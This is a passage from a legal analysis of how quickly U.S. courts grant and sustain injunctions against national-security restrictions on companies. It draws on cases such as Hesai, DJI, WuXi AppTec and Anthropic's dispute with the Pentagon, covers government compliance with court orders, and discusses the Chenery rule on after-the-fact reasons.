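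The victory was also incomplete, because the Supreme Court left refunds to the lower courts and Trump announced replacement tariffs under a different statute the same day. Importers could at least hope to get their money back, but there is no equivalent refund for an AI company whose customers have moved to a competitor. A company losing $20 million a week, as in the earlier example, would lose about $926 million in 324 days.

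Judges can move somewhat faster when a law sets a deadline. In April 2024, Congress gave TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, until January 19, 2025, to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. The company sued and lost in the D.C. Circuit, then lost again in the Supreme Court two days before the deadline, 268 days after the law was signed. A full set of rulings on a serious national-security question is unlikely to come much faster, and a company that is losing business usually can't wait nearly that long.

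### Companies that fought national-security restrictions

The next table follows nine disputes from the government's first action, with the number of days since that action in brackets. The Pentagon listed Xiaomi, Luokung, DJI, Hesai, WuXi AppTec and Alibaba as Chinese military companies under one of two successive laws. The earlier list barred Americans from investing in the companies, and the current one, the Section 1260H list, mainly keeps them out of government contracts.

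| Company | Government action | Suit | First ruling | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky (antivirus software) | September 13, 2017 | December 18, 2017 (96) | May 30, 2018: loses (259) | Loses appeal November 30, 2018 (443) |
| TikTok | August 6, 2020 | August 24, 2020 (18) | September 27, 2020: injunction (52) | President Biden revokes the order June 9, 2021 (307) |
| WeChat | August 6, 2020 | August 21, 2020 (15) | September 19, 2020: injunction (44) | Biden revokes the order June 9, 2021 (307) |
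| Xiaomi (phones) | January 14, 2021 | January 29, 2021 (15) | March 12, 2021: injunction (57) | Court cancels the listing by agreement May 25, 2021 (131) |
| Luokung (mapping) | January 14, 2021 | Early March 2021 (about 50) | May 5, 2021: injunction (111) | Left off the replacement list June 3, 2021 (140) |
| DJI (drones) | October 5, 2022 | October 18, 2024 (744) | September 26, 2025: loses (1,087) | Wins part of its appeal August 14, 2026 (1,409); case continues |
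| Hesai (lidar) | January 31, 2024 | May 13, 2024 (103) | July 11, 2025: loses (527) | Wins its appeal August 18, 2026 (930), but stays listed |
| WuXi AppTec (drug research) | June 8, 2026 | June 11, 2026 (3) | August 7, 2026: injunction (60) | Injunction lasts until final judgment |
| Alibaba | June 8, 2026 | By June 23, 2026 (15) | July 5, 2026: narrow order (27) | Wider injunction October 26, 2026 (140) |

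Six of the nine won an injunction, between 44 and 140 days after the government's action, with a median of about 58 days. These figures use the later and wider of Alibaba's two orders. Anthropic got its injunction in 27 days. Alibaba's first order came equally soon, but it covered only a rule against defense contractors sharing lobbyists with listed companies. Fortune (2026) reports that lobbyists had been dropping the Chinese companies to keep their American defense clients. Alibaba's wider injunction, on October 26, covered the contract restrictions themselves (Baptista and Chen, *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*, 2026).

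Much of the delay came before the companies sued. DJI waited two years, partly because it first asked the Pentagon to remove it from the list. Hesai took more than three months. WuXi was ready in three days, probably because it had been expecting the decision since February, when the Pentagon published a list that included WuXi, then withdrew it about an hour later. Alibaba had the same warning. A company penalized three days after receiving an ultimatum can't prepare as well.

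Kaspersky's case shows how a company can lose its claim by waiting to sue. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to find the Russian company's antivirus software on their systems and, after 90 days, to start removing it. Kaspersky used those 90 days to argue its case to the department, which confirmed the order on December 6. Six days later Trump signed an act of Congress banning the software. Kaspersky sued over the order the following week, but the judge found that canceling it would no longer help, since the statute would keep the company out anyway. Trying to persuade an agency first is reasonable, and cheaper than suing, but it gives the government time to find a stronger legal basis for its action.

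The figures in the table make the courts look slower than they were in the TikTok, WeChat and Xiaomi cases, where the judges knew exactly when the harm would begin and ruled before it did. Trump's orders of August 2020 took effect only after 45 days, and the judge in TikTok's case ruled a few hours before the app was due to be removed from American app stores. A group of WeChat users, suing without the app's owner, Tencent, won an injunction a day before that ban would have started. Xiaomi won three days before the investment ban was due to start. Trump's ban on Anthropic took effect immediately, so no judge could have ruled before the damage started.

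Delaying a restriction's legal effect doesn't always help, though, as *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, shows. WuXi does research and manufacturing for drug companies and gets about 70 percent of its revenue from American customers. The ban on its Pentagon contracts began on June 30, three weeks after the listing. A wider law that could stop federal contractors from using its services depended on a second list, which the White House budget office did not have to publish until December. Customers and suppliers did not wait for either date, and within weeks they had canceled contracts and moved their business to competitors.

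WuXi's case also shows what takes time after a company sues. WuXi filed its complaint on June 11 but took another 18 days to prepare its request for a preliminary injunction, which it filed on June 29. The government's response and the judge's work took 39 more days, with a hearing on July 22 and a 35-page opinion from Judge James Boasberg 16 days later. Some of that time was useful because the Pentagon had published only one sentence to explain the listing, and an immediate hearing would have been limited to that sentence. WuXi saw the internal report behind it only when the government produced parts of its record for the court.

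Most of the companies in the table were foreign, and the government accused them of ties to foreign governments. An American AI company that refuses a contract term may have a stronger claim that the government is punishing it for its speech, and judges may be less likely to see it as a threat. But when the judges in Washington refused Anthropic a stay, they were most worried that the military was using its software in operations, which was not true of any of the Chinese companies.

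### Hesai's two and a half years

Hesai makes lidar sensors, which measure distances with light and help cars steer themselves. The Pentagon listed the company on January 31, 2024, without warning, and Hesai sued in May. It did not get an injunction before both sides moved for summary judgment. By August the company seemed to have won. WTTL's *Chinese Sensor Firm Gets DoD Relief* relays a Financial Times report that the Pentagon would remove Hesai from the list because government lawyers had concluded they could not win.

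On October 15, 2024, the Pentagon removed Hesai from its list and immediately listed it again. It had told the court that it had new information, and the second decision added reasons and evidence. Hesai then had to amend its complaint, and both sides had to rewrite their summary judgment motions. The Pentagon may have been correcting a weak decision, as a court would have told it to do. But Hesai had to start over after eight and a half months on the list.

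Judge Paul Friedman upheld the second listing in July 2025. He rejected part of the Pentagon's reading of the statute but still found that the law covered Hesai, according to Export Compliance Daily's *DC Court Upholds Hesai's Designation as Chinese Military Company* (2025). He did not decide whether the Pentagon should have given the company a hearing, because he thought one would have made no difference.

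The D.C. Circuit disagreed 13 months later. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) wrote for a unanimous panel that the Pentagon should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it respond before making the decision final. The panel relied on earlier cases in which even groups the State Department had labeled foreign terrorist organizations were entitled to notice first, unless the government could show a specific reason to delay it.

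The Pentagon's reason for not giving notice was that companies could use the warning to hide their ties to the Chinese government, by selling assets or concealing who owned them. That worry is sensible in general, and courts have let officials seize a yacht without notice because the owner could sail it away. But Hesai's shares trade publicly, and it had already been on the list for months when the Pentagon made its second decision. The Pentagon couldn't explain what Hesai could hide after a second warning that it couldn't have hidden after the first listing.

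The panel also did not accept that the lack of a hearing was harmless. Hesai had not identified any evidence that would have changed the Pentagon's decision, but it had never had the chance to answer the evidence against it, and the judges refused to guess what would have happened if it had.

After 930 days, Hesai won the right to a hearing on its 2024 listing, but the ruling gave it little practical relief. The panel left that listing in force while the Pentagon corrected its procedure, and the Pentagon had already put Hesai on a new list in June 2026, while the judges were considering the appeal. The panel reasoned that the new listing made the old one less important to national security, but also made canceling the old one less useful to Hesai.

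The ruling may do more for the next company, because a hearing before a listing takes effect can prevent harm that a later judgment can't repair, and it doesn't depend on how fast a court works. But companies have to make the right argument. Four days earlier, Garcia (2026) had rejected DJI's similar complaint that it got no warning, in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*. Hesai argued that the listing automatically excluded it from government contracts. DJI argued on appeal only that the listing largely prevented it from doing business, which was hard to prove because DJI is the world's leading drone maker.

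DJI won on a different point. The Pentagon had blacked out its whole explanation of how DJI contributes to China's defense industry, and the district judge had relied on other material instead. The appeals court sent the case back so that the judge could read the secret version. Almost four years after its first listing, DJI was still waiting for a final ruling. Secret evidence slows a case even when everyone acts in good faith, because judges have to decide who may see it before they can weigh it.

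### The cases that averages leave out

Averaging only the finished cases in the table makes the courts look faster than they are. The disputes over Kaspersky, TikTok, WeChat, Xiaomi and Luokung lasted 266 days on average. Adding the unfinished Hesai and DJI disputes, counted up to August 2026, raises the average to 524 days, and it will keep rising until they end. The median stays at 307 days, so it is the safer figure to quote, but it would also change if there were more unfinished cases.

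The official statistics have the same weakness on a much larger scale, because U.S. Courts calculates its median case length only from cases that closed during the year. In June 2024, almost 42 percent of the civil cases pending in the district courts were more than three years old, but the median case that ended that year had lasted only 8.1 months. A year later the median jumped to 22.5 months because one district in northern Florida had closed a large group of old lawsuits, mostly by veterans who blamed faulty earplugs for their hearing loss. That district accounted for 148,428 of the country's 355,243 closed cases in the year to September 2025. The median later fell back to 6.9 months.

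Of the five finished cases in the table, only Kaspersky's ended with a court deciding who was right. The other four ended in 2021 because a new administration dropped or replaced its predecessor's measures. Without the 2020 election, those cases might have lasted as long as Hesai's. An AI company can't count on an election coming soon enough, and a new president might keep the restriction.

The median wait of 58 days for an injunction covers only the companies that won one. Kaspersky, DJI and Hesai never got interim relief, so they have no waiting time to include. A company deciding whether to sue can treat 58 days as the typical wait if it wins an injunction, but it may not win one.

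These figures leave out companies that never sue. The Pentagon added 17 parent companies and 48 subsidiaries to its list on June 8, 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), bringing the total to 188 (Fortune, 2026). Only a small fraction of them appear in the table. Some of the others probably do work with the Chinese military and would lose. Some may sell too little in the United States to justify the cost of a lawsuit, and others may prefer to negotiate. Court statistics also leave out the time companies spend asking the Pentagon to reconsider. The Pentagon listed Tencent in January 2025, and the company was still seeking its removal when Alibaba was added 17 months later (Fortune, 2026).

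The list doesn't show which of these reasons is most common. But for AI companies, the missing cases may matter most, because a company that expects to lose its customers before a court can act is more likely to comply without suing, and so never appear in the data. The June restriction on Fable 5 was nearly missing too, since Legion's abandoned suit is the only court record of it.

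## Who gets an injunction, and whether it holds

Six of the nine companies that fought national-security restrictions won an injunction, but nine disputes are too few to estimate a new plaintiff's odds. The hundreds of suits against the executive branch since January 2025 are a larger sample, but estimates of how often the government loses range from a third of cases to 85 percent, mostly because they divide by different totals.

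### How often judges block the government

Above the Law's 85 percent figure for 2025 covers only challenges that were connected to executive orders and had a clear outcome. *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power* (Thanawala, 2026) is an Associated Press review of court records. Its figures imply that courts had at least temporarily blocked the government in roughly 250 of more than 700 lawsuits, or about a third, in the administration's first 15 months. The total of more than 700 includes suits that no judge had yet decided.

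According to Above the Law, Democratic appointees granted preliminary injunctions in roughly 60 percent of cases and Republican appointees in about 42 percent.

That gap could decide whether a company holds out. In the earlier example of a company losing $20 million a week, a 60 percent chance of winning made it worth waiting up to ten weeks for a ruling. At 42 percent, the limit falls to five and a half weeks.

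Challengers often file where they expect sympathetic judges, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Reigns Supreme in High Court Emergency Docket Decisions*. Anthropic could choose its court for only half of its dispute, because challenges under section 4713 must go to the D.C. Circuit.

National security seems to matter less than Posner and Vermeule predict, since the nine companies won injunctions about as often as other plaintiffs. But those nine had judged their cases worth bringing, and none was supplying software to the military during a war.

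### What happens to an injunction on appeal

The best evidence on whether early orders last comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026). The report identifies 34 cases in which, between January 20 and June 27, 2025, federal courts blocked a policy for everyone it affected, and gives each order's status as of June 27, 2026.

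| Position after a year | Cases |
|---|---|
| Nationwide injunction still in force | 14 |
| Narrower order in force, protecting a class or only the plaintiffs | 4 |
| A court had struck down the policy itself | 3 |
| A higher court had suspended or canceled the order | 8 |
| Plaintiffs had dropped the case | 5 |

The plaintiffs still had some protection, or had won outright, in 21 of the 34 cases, and higher courts had removed that protection in eight. These were among the most contested orders of the year, and an injunction for one company may attract less resistance. But the table shows the cases at only one point in time, and a company could lose its customers while an appeals court suspends an order that it later restores.

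Results varied even among cases on the same subject. Two of the 34 orders concerned federal funding. An appeals court upheld the order against new limits on overhead payments in medical research grants, while the Supreme Court suspended the order on foreign aid.

Which appeals judges hear a case also makes a difference. ABA Journal's *Trump’s appellate judge appointees have voted overwhelmingly in his favor* reports a New York Times count for 2025, in which Trump's appeals court appointees voted 133 times to let his policies take effect and 12 times against. The Times counted votes, so a single case can appear more than once. Trump appointed two of the three judges on Anthropic's panel in Washington, Katsas and Rao. But the third judge, Henderson, who later dissented from the final ruling, noted no disagreement when the panel refused a stay in April.

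Supporters of the administration blame the district judges. Chad Mizelle, a former senior Justice Department official quoted by Fox News, counted 133 rulings from 2025 that higher courts suspended or overturned, compared with nine in President Biden's four years. He didn't give the number of rulings that survived. District judges also ruled against Trump much more often, which gave the appeals courts more to overturn. The Congressional Research Service counts 28 cases with nationwide injunctions under Biden and 50 in the first 17 months of Trump's second term.

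The government does best in the Supreme Court. Bloomberg Law found that the Court favored the administration in 21 of 27 emergency orders up to January 2026. The Brennan Center's *Supreme Court Abuse of the Shadow Docket Under Trump* (2026) gives a similar rate, 80 percent, for a year in which the Court considered more than 30 applications. According to Walker's *Trump leans on SCOTUS shadow docket more than Biden, Obama and Bush* (2026), the administration had filed 41 emergency applications there by September 28, 2026. Biden's administration filed 19 in four years, and the Bush and Obama administrations together filed eight in 16 years.

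Other applicants do much worse. Vladeck (2026), in *255. Closing the Book on OT2025*, counted only 21 grants among the full Court's 133 rulings on emergency applications of all kinds in the term that ended in October 2026.

A company with an injunction doesn't necessarily have an 80 percent chance of losing it, because the government's lawyers choose which cases to take to the Supreme Court, and presumably choose the ones they expect to win. Courts had blocked the government in roughly 250 lawsuits by the spring of 2026, so most of those orders never led to an emergency application. In Anthropic's case, the government didn't ask the Ninth Circuit for an emergency stay.

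The Justice Department told Walker that its success shows how often lower courts block lawful policies without justification, and that litigation could otherwise delay any administration's priorities for years. The complaint about delay is fair, and companies make it too. But an emergency order decides only what happens while the case is pending. The Court often gives no reasons, so a company's lawyers have trouble predicting whether the next injunction will survive.

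### New limits on what a judge can order

Three recent developments affect what a company gains if it wins. The first is *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court held that federal judges generally may not issue an injunction broader than the plaintiffs need for complete relief. An injunction may still benefit other people if the judge can't fully protect the plaintiffs any other way. The Court didn't decide whether judges can still cancel or suspend a whole policy under the Administrative Procedure Act, and it left class actions available.

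*CASA* does little harm to a company that the government has singled out. To protect Anthropic, Judge Lin had to stop officials from punishing contractors that dealt with it, so those contractors benefited too. The ruling would matter much more for a rule that covers the whole industry. Suppose one AI supplier won an injunction against Hegseth's policy of requiring "any lawful use" in every AI contract. Its competitors might get no protection unless they also sued. If they accepted the Pentagon's terms instead, the supplier would keep its safety commitment but could still lose the work to them.

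Customers have the same problem. If Legion had won an injunction against the June export restriction, the judge might have restored access to Fable 5 only for Legion.

The Congressional Research Service found 16 new cases with nationwide injunctions in the year after *CASA*, compared with 34 in the five months before it. The ruling probably explains part of the drop, but Trump was also issuing fewer executive orders, and some plaintiffs were switching to other kinds of suits.

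Two other Supreme Court orders from 2025 affect companies whose contracts the government cancels. In April, in *Department of Education v. California*, the Court suspended a district judge's order that the department keep paying teacher-training grants it had canceled. The Court reasoned that the APA probably doesn't let a district judge enforce a contractual obligation to pay money, and that such claims belong in the Court of Federal Claims.

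The Court made a finer distinction that August in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*, a dispute over canceled medical research grants. Ballotpedia's *Supreme Court emergency orders related to the Trump administration, 2025* records that four justices would have granted the government's request in full and four would have denied it entirely. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's deciding vote meant that the researchers had to take their claims over canceled grants to the Court of Federal Claims but could still challenge the agency's general guidance in a district court.

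An AI company that sues over a canceled contract may therefore end up in a court that can award money later but ordinarily can't make the agency continue the contract in the meantime. Anthropic avoided this by challenging the ban and the designations rather than the loss of its $200 million agreement. Other companies can do the same if the government punishes them in ways that go beyond canceling the contract. If an agency cancels a contract without comment, the company may have no claim that a district judge can hear quickly.

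The contract rulings also make safety commitments harder to enforce. If the Pentagon signed a contract that barred mass surveillance and then broke it, the company's natural claim would be for breach of contract. The Court of Federal Claims would ask how much money the company had lost, which might be nothing, since the people harmed would be those under surveillance.

The third development is the government's demand for security bonds. Under the federal rules, a plaintiff who wins an injunction normally has to put up money to cover the other side's losses if the injunction proves to be a mistake. In March 2025 the White House told agencies to ask for these bonds routinely. Judges can set the amount very low, and often do when the defendant is the government.

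In Anthropic's case, the government argued that an injunction might force it to spend money on technology it didn't want. Judge Lin set the bond at $100 because her order didn't require the government to buy anything. A company that asks a judge to keep its contract running would have a weaker answer to that argument, and a small company might not be able to afford a larger bond.

### Two rulings thirteen days apart

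Judge Lin's injunction and the D.C. Circuit's refusal of a stay show how much depends on the way judges apply the tests.

| | Judge Lin, March 26 | D.C. Circuit, April 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Is Anthropic likely to win? | Yes, on retaliation, due process and the APA | Not decided |
| Will it suffer irreparable harm? | Yes, to its rights, reputation and business | Yes, to some degree, but mainly financial |
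| Would an order harm the government? | Very little | Yes, by interfering with military operations |
| Result | Most of the measures blocked | Exclusion stays in force, with a faster hearing |

Anthropic had also asked Judge Lin for a temporary restraining order. The next day, she decided to treat the request as one for a preliminary injunction, so that the government could respond and she would have more evidence. The delay hurt Anthropic commercially but helped its case. The government produced Michael's risk memorandum only when it answered Anthropic's motion, and the complaints in it about the company's conduct in the press became some of the best evidence of retaliation. If Judge Lin had ruled on the first day, she would have had the two social media posts but not the memorandum.

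The government argued that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had accepted its terms. Judge Lin replied that the right comparison was with a company that had refused the terms without criticizing them in public. She thought the Pentagon would then just have stopped using Claude.

Judge Lin treated the likely constitutional violations as irreparable harm in themselves. She also relied on Anthropic's account of its losses, which was more detailed in March than the evidence in her August ruling. The company's executives said that three contractors had ended their contracts or received government instructions to do so, and that three deals worth more than $180 million in total had collapsed shortly before signing.

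The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic would lose money it could never recover, but it didn't give separate weight to the constitutional claims. It reasoned that a hearing mattered to the company only as a way to keep its contracts, and that Anthropic hadn't shown that the government had silenced it. Judge Lin, following Ninth Circuit precedent, required no such proof. The D.C. Circuit's approach gives companies an awkward incentive to stay quiet, because a company that keeps speaking out under pressure weakens its claim of harm.

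The judges in Washington also cited two of Amodei's reassuring statements as reasons to doubt the size of Anthropic's losses. On March 5 he had written publicly that the designation would leave the "vast majority" of customers unaffected. He had also told employees that the public saw Anthropic as heroes and that its app was second in the App Store. A company in this position has to calm its customers while telling a court that it faces serious damage, and the judges will also read what it tells customers.

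The courts disagreed most about how an order would affect the government. Judge Lin saw almost no harm, since the Pentagon could still stop using Claude. The D.C. Circuit thought a stay would make the military prolong its dealings with "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services" during an active conflict. It weighed this against "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and found for the government.

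The D.C. Circuit's concern is more convincing for contractors than for the Pentagon's own purchases. A stay would have suspended the exclusion and removed the Pentagon's simplest way to keep Claude out of its contractors' work, but it wouldn't have required the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. The judges also noted that the Pentagon relied on Anthropic for updates, and that the two sides had recently disagreed about which military uses the existing terms allowed. Those are real reasons not to force a supplier on a military at war, even if the government later turns out to have broken the law.

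The D.C. Circuit decided the matter on the balance of harms, so it didn't assess how strong Anthropic's legal claims were, although it called them substantial and ordered a fast schedule. A company can therefore have a good case and still get no interim relief in wartime. The government also suggested that the statute gives the court no power to grant a stay in section 4713 cases, and the judges left that question open.

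### Why one order wasn't enough

Judge Lin had no power over the section 4713 exclusion. Either of the Pentagon's two designations was enough to keep Claude out of its systems, and the broader one was still in effect after March 26.

Even a legal blogger at The Volokh Conspiracy was still trying to work out how the April order fitted with the March injunction when posting it in *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*. A cautious contractor who read both orders might well have stopped using Claude until someone could explain them.

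The injunction may also have made Anthropic's D.C. Circuit case harder to win, because it had reduced the harm the company still faced in April. The court stressed that the Pentagon wasn't stopping contractors from using Claude in work for other customers.

Officials can repeat this tactic simply by sending another letter, but the company has to defeat the second designation in a different court, under a different statute and possibly under a different test for interim relief. The government has a legitimate reason to cite every law that applies, since a judge may reject one of them. But partial relief can leave the company unable to sell to its most important customer.

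### Whether officials obey

*The Endgame of Administrative Law* (2018), by the legal scholar Nicholas Parrillo, examined how federal judges treated agencies that disobeyed them. Agencies often complied imperfectly, especially when a judge had ordered them to do something rather than stop doing it. Judges were willing to hold agencies in contempt, a formal finding that someone has disobeyed a court. But when judges tried to add a fine or threatened to jail an official, higher courts almost always stopped them. Parrillo concluded that a contempt finding still deterred officials because it shamed them.

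Shame seems to have deterred officials less since 2025. Thanawala found 31 lawsuits over policies and similar actions in which a district judge ruled that the government was violating an order, about one in eight of the suits in which courts had blocked the government. Former judges and legal scholars could recall at most a few violations in the full term of any other recent administration.

Other counts use looser definitions. The Independent's *What order?* reports a Washington Post analysis that found accusations of resistance to 57 of 165 orders from the first months of the term, or about a third. The alleged resistance included slow responses and misleading court filings. Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025, updated to March 2026) lists 34 cases in which judges raised concerns about non-compliance, though some of those judges never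 made a formal finding. The one-in-eight figure is the most useful for a company because it is based on rulings and has a clear total.

All these figures leave out most individual immigration cases, where the numbers are far higher. *1,444 Cases* (Pompilio, 2026) lists 1,444 challenges to immigration detention since January 2025 in which the government failed to comply with a court order, up from 300 in April 2026. The total counts each case once, though many cases involved several violations (Pompilio, *Tracking Government Non-Compliance in Habeas Corpus Cases*).

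Part of the increase may come from better searching. Lawfare explains that the courts' filing system has no label for a violated order, and that some violations in New Jersey became known only because the government admitted them in a different case. We also can't turn 1,444 into a rate without the total number of detention orders.

The White House says that it complies with lawful rulings and that higher courts have overturned unlawful ones. Justice Department lawyers usually argue that the wording of the order did not cover the disputed conduct. Will Chamberlain, a lawyer at the conservative Article III Project, told Thanawala that officials are "generally complying, appealing and winning".

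Appeals court rulings partly support that reply. In 15 of the 31 lawsuits, a higher court allowed the underlying policy, limited the district judge's response to the violation, or did both. But a party normally has to obey an order until a higher court suspends it, even if the order is wrong. A later government victory also doesn't bring back customers who left while officials were ignoring an injunction.

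Judges can pressure the government to obey their orders. Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge in Minnesota, ordered the head of the immigration agency ICE to appear in court in person, then canceled the hearing after ICE released the detainee. He also published a list of 96 orders the government had violated in 74 cases since January 1, 2026, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Just Security recommends both calling senior officials to testify and publicizing violations. In September, a Trump-appointed judge again held the administration in contempt over a deportation (Lotz, 2026, *Trump-appointed judge again holds admin in contempt over deportation*).

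The government is more likely to comply with an injunction won by an AI company than with one won by a detainee. Judge Lin's injunction mostly required agencies to stop doing something, and Parrillo found such orders easier to enforce. Officials followed it, though the section 4713 exclusion meant they gave up little by doing so.

A more likely danger for a company is that an agency follows the wording of an order but gets the same result another way. In December 2025 a judge permanently blocked the Education Department from ending grants for school mental health staff. Sixteen states now say the department got around the order by initially guaranteeing only six months of funding, and some school districts have issued layoff notices. The department replies that it wanted to check the schools' progress first and that the order didn't forbid the limit. Similarly, an agency that wanted to follow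 Trump's directive could drop Claude and cite the price, and Anthropic would have to prove the price wasn't the real reason.

After a judge stopped the Department of Homeland Security from tying disaster relief to states' cooperation on immigration, the department kept the condition in some grants but wrote that it would apply only if a higher court overturned the injunction. The judge called this "ham-handed" and an attempt to bully the states. A similar clause in defense contracts, excluding Anthropic's products if the government won its appeal, would give contractors a reason to switch suppliers while the injunction was still in force.

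## When the government changes its reasons

An agency that loses in court cannot legally defend its old decision with new reasons, but it can often make the same decision again with a better explanation. How much this harms a company depends mostly on whether the government's action stays in force while officials work on that explanation.

### Only the reasons given at the time

The rule comes from a dispute over shares in a utility company. In the late 1930s, Christopher Chenery and other managers of the Federal Water Service Corporation bought preferred stock while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was reviewing the company's plans to reorganize. The SEC refused to let them exchange that stock for shares in the new company on the same terms as other preferred stockholders, because it believed earlier court decisions on managers' duties required it to refuse. In *SEC v. Chenery*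 (1943), the Supreme Court found that they did not. The SEC's lawyers offered other arguments, based on the commission's experience with reorganizations, but the Court refused to uphold the order on grounds the SEC hadn't relied on when it acted.

Congress had given the decision to the SEC. If judges upheld it for a reason the SEC had never adopted, the judges, or the lawyers who suggested the reason, would be making the decision instead. The rule also encourages officials to think before they act, because they can't count on lawyers to supply missing reasons later.

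The SEC then reconsidered and ruled against the managers again, this time relying on its own experience and the wording of the statute. The Supreme Court upheld the new order in 1947. Justice Robert Jackson objected in dissent that the Court was approving the same order it had struck down four years earlier.

*Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) applied the rule to a highway the government wanted to run through a park in Memphis. Federal law allowed money for such a road only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative. Transportation Secretary John Volpe had approved the route without written findings, and his lawyers defended it with statements prepared for the lawsuit. The Supreme Court rejected these as after-the-fact reasons and sent the case back for a review of everything Volpe had before him when he decided. The Court added that judges may sometimes question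 officials directly about their reasons, but if the officials made formal findings, the challenger first needs strong evidence of bad faith. Volpe reconsidered the route and declined to approve it in 1973, and the state never built the road through the park.

Two years after *Overton Park*, the Court made clear that an explanation can be short. In *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), a federal bank regulator refused to charter a new bank in South Carolina and explained why in a brief letter. A lower court wanted a fresh trial on whether the bank deserved its charter. The Supreme Court told it to use the existing record and, if that didn't explain enough, to ask the regulator for more. A four-page memorandum can therefore be adequate if it contains the real reasons and some evidence for them.

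The same rule normally bars a company from giving the judge evidence that the agency never saw, which is hard on a company that had no warning. When Anthropic gave Judge Lin a sworn account of how its models work on Pentagon systems, the government objected that the company should have sent it to the Pentagon instead. In her August ruling for the Northern District of California, Lin replied that Anthropic hadn't known the basis for the designation until after it sued, and she accepted the account as technical background.

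### Four policies and the time they took

Four Supreme Court cases from 2018 to 2022 show how the rule works when the government or its opponents are in a hurry. The days in the table run from the government's first decision to the Supreme Court's ruling.

| Policy | First decision | Supreme Court ruling | Days | Whom delay helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel ban | January 27, 2017 | June 26, 2018 | 515 | Travelers at first, then the government |
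| Citizenship question in the census | March 26, 2018 | June 27, 2019 | 458 | Opponents of the question |
| Ending DACA | September 5, 2017 | June 18, 2020 | 1,017 | Immigrants protected by DACA |
| Ending "Remain in Mexico" | June 1, 2021 | June 30, 2022 | 394 | Texas and Missouri |

President Trump's first travel ban stopped most travel from seven mainly Muslim countries. A judge blocked it nationwide after a week. Trump signed a narrower version in March 2017, and judges blocked its main parts just as it was due to take effect. He issued a third version on September 24, after a review of how well nearly every country shared information about its travelers. The Supreme Court let it take full effect on December 4, while appeals continued, and upheld it five to four in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018). The challengers argued that the security reasons were a cover for Trump's campaign promise to keep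 Muslims out. The majority considered his statements but held that a believable security purpose was enough.

The *Chenery* rule doesn't formally bind the president, because the APA doesn't count him as an agency. But the travel bans show how the government can benefit from a second attempt. For most of the 311 days before the last version took full effect, travelers with close family or other ties in the United States could still enter. The administration used that time to produce a decision that looked much more like the result of an inquiry, then kept the ban in force until President Biden ended it in January 2021.

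The government ran out of time in the census case. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens, and said that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. But during the lawsuit, the government added more than 12,000 pages of documents to the record. They showed that Ross had begun working on the question about a week after taking office, that his staff had looked for another agency willing to request it, and that the Justice Department had asked for it only after Ross contacted the attorney general.

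In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the law and the evidence allowed Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. It still sent the decision back because the one reason he gave "seems to have been contrived". The government had told the courts that it had to settle the questionnaire by the end of June 2019 to print it on time, and the Court ruled on June 27. Officials spent two weeks looking for a way to continue with a new reason, then gave up, though they might have succeeded with another year.

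Since 2012, the DACA program has protected from deportation people who came to the United States illegally as children. In 2017 Acting Homeland Security Secretary Elaine Duke ended it for about 700,000 people, mainly because the attorney general had told her it was unlawful. Judges ordered the department to keep renewing people's protection. In April 2018 a judge in Washington gave the department 90 days to explain its decision better. Duke's successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, responded with a memorandum that left the decision in place and added policy reasons for it.

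The Supreme Court disregarded most of Nielsen's reasons in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). It explained that an agency in her position can either explain its original reasons more fully or make a new decision with new reasons, following every procedure that a new decision requires. Nielsen had chosen to defend the old decision, so the Court judged it by Duke's reasons, and Duke hadn't considered how far people had built their lives around the program. Justice Brett Kavanaugh objected that the rule should exclude arguments invented by lawyers, not a memorandum by the head of the department. The administration started again in July 2020, but Biden took office before it could finish, and he kept the program.

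The same rule applied when the Biden administration tried to end "Remain in Mexico", a program that made many asylum seekers wait in Mexico for their hearings. Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas ended the program with a seven-page memorandum in June 2021. Texas and Missouri sued, and in August a judge ordered the department to restart it. Mayorkas then took the second of the two choices in *Regents* and made a new decision on October 29, with a 39-page explanation.

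In *Biden v. Texas* (2022), the Supreme Court accepted this as a new decision, even though Mayorkas had wanted the same result all along. It left the lower court to judge whether the new reasons were good enough. The states still gained from the delay, because the department had to operate the program from December 2021 until August 2022.

In these cases, delay usually helped the side that could accept the status quo. A court order kept DACA and Remain in Mexico in operation, and the census had a printing deadline. Delay hurts a company that the government has excluded with immediate effect, unless the company quickly wins an injunction. The company loses business every month that officials spend improving their reasons, and usually no deadline forces them to stop.

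### The memorandum of March 2

In the California case over the Pentagon's section 3252 designation, the government relied on *Biden v. Texas* to argue that Hegseth was entitled to have a result in mind before his staff did the analysis. Judge Lin didn't dispute that principle, but she compared how the two decisions were made. In *Biden v. Texas*, the Homeland Security Department had taken six weeks over its second decision, on a question it had already studied once. At the Pentagon, Under Secretary Emil Michael dated his four-page risk memorandum March 2, one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation.

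The record contained older material, such as the contract emails, Dario Amodei's January essay and press articles, but only one of the documents that the government offered in support of the designation predated Hegseth's order. It was a vendor's background report on Anthropic dated February 26, two days after Hegseth's ultimatum, and Judge Lin found no evidence in it of the risks that Michael described. The government also relied on an angry internal message by Amodei that had leaked to the press. The government's own index dated the article about it March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, so the message couldn't have influenced him.

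The government's account of the risk also changed during the lawsuit:

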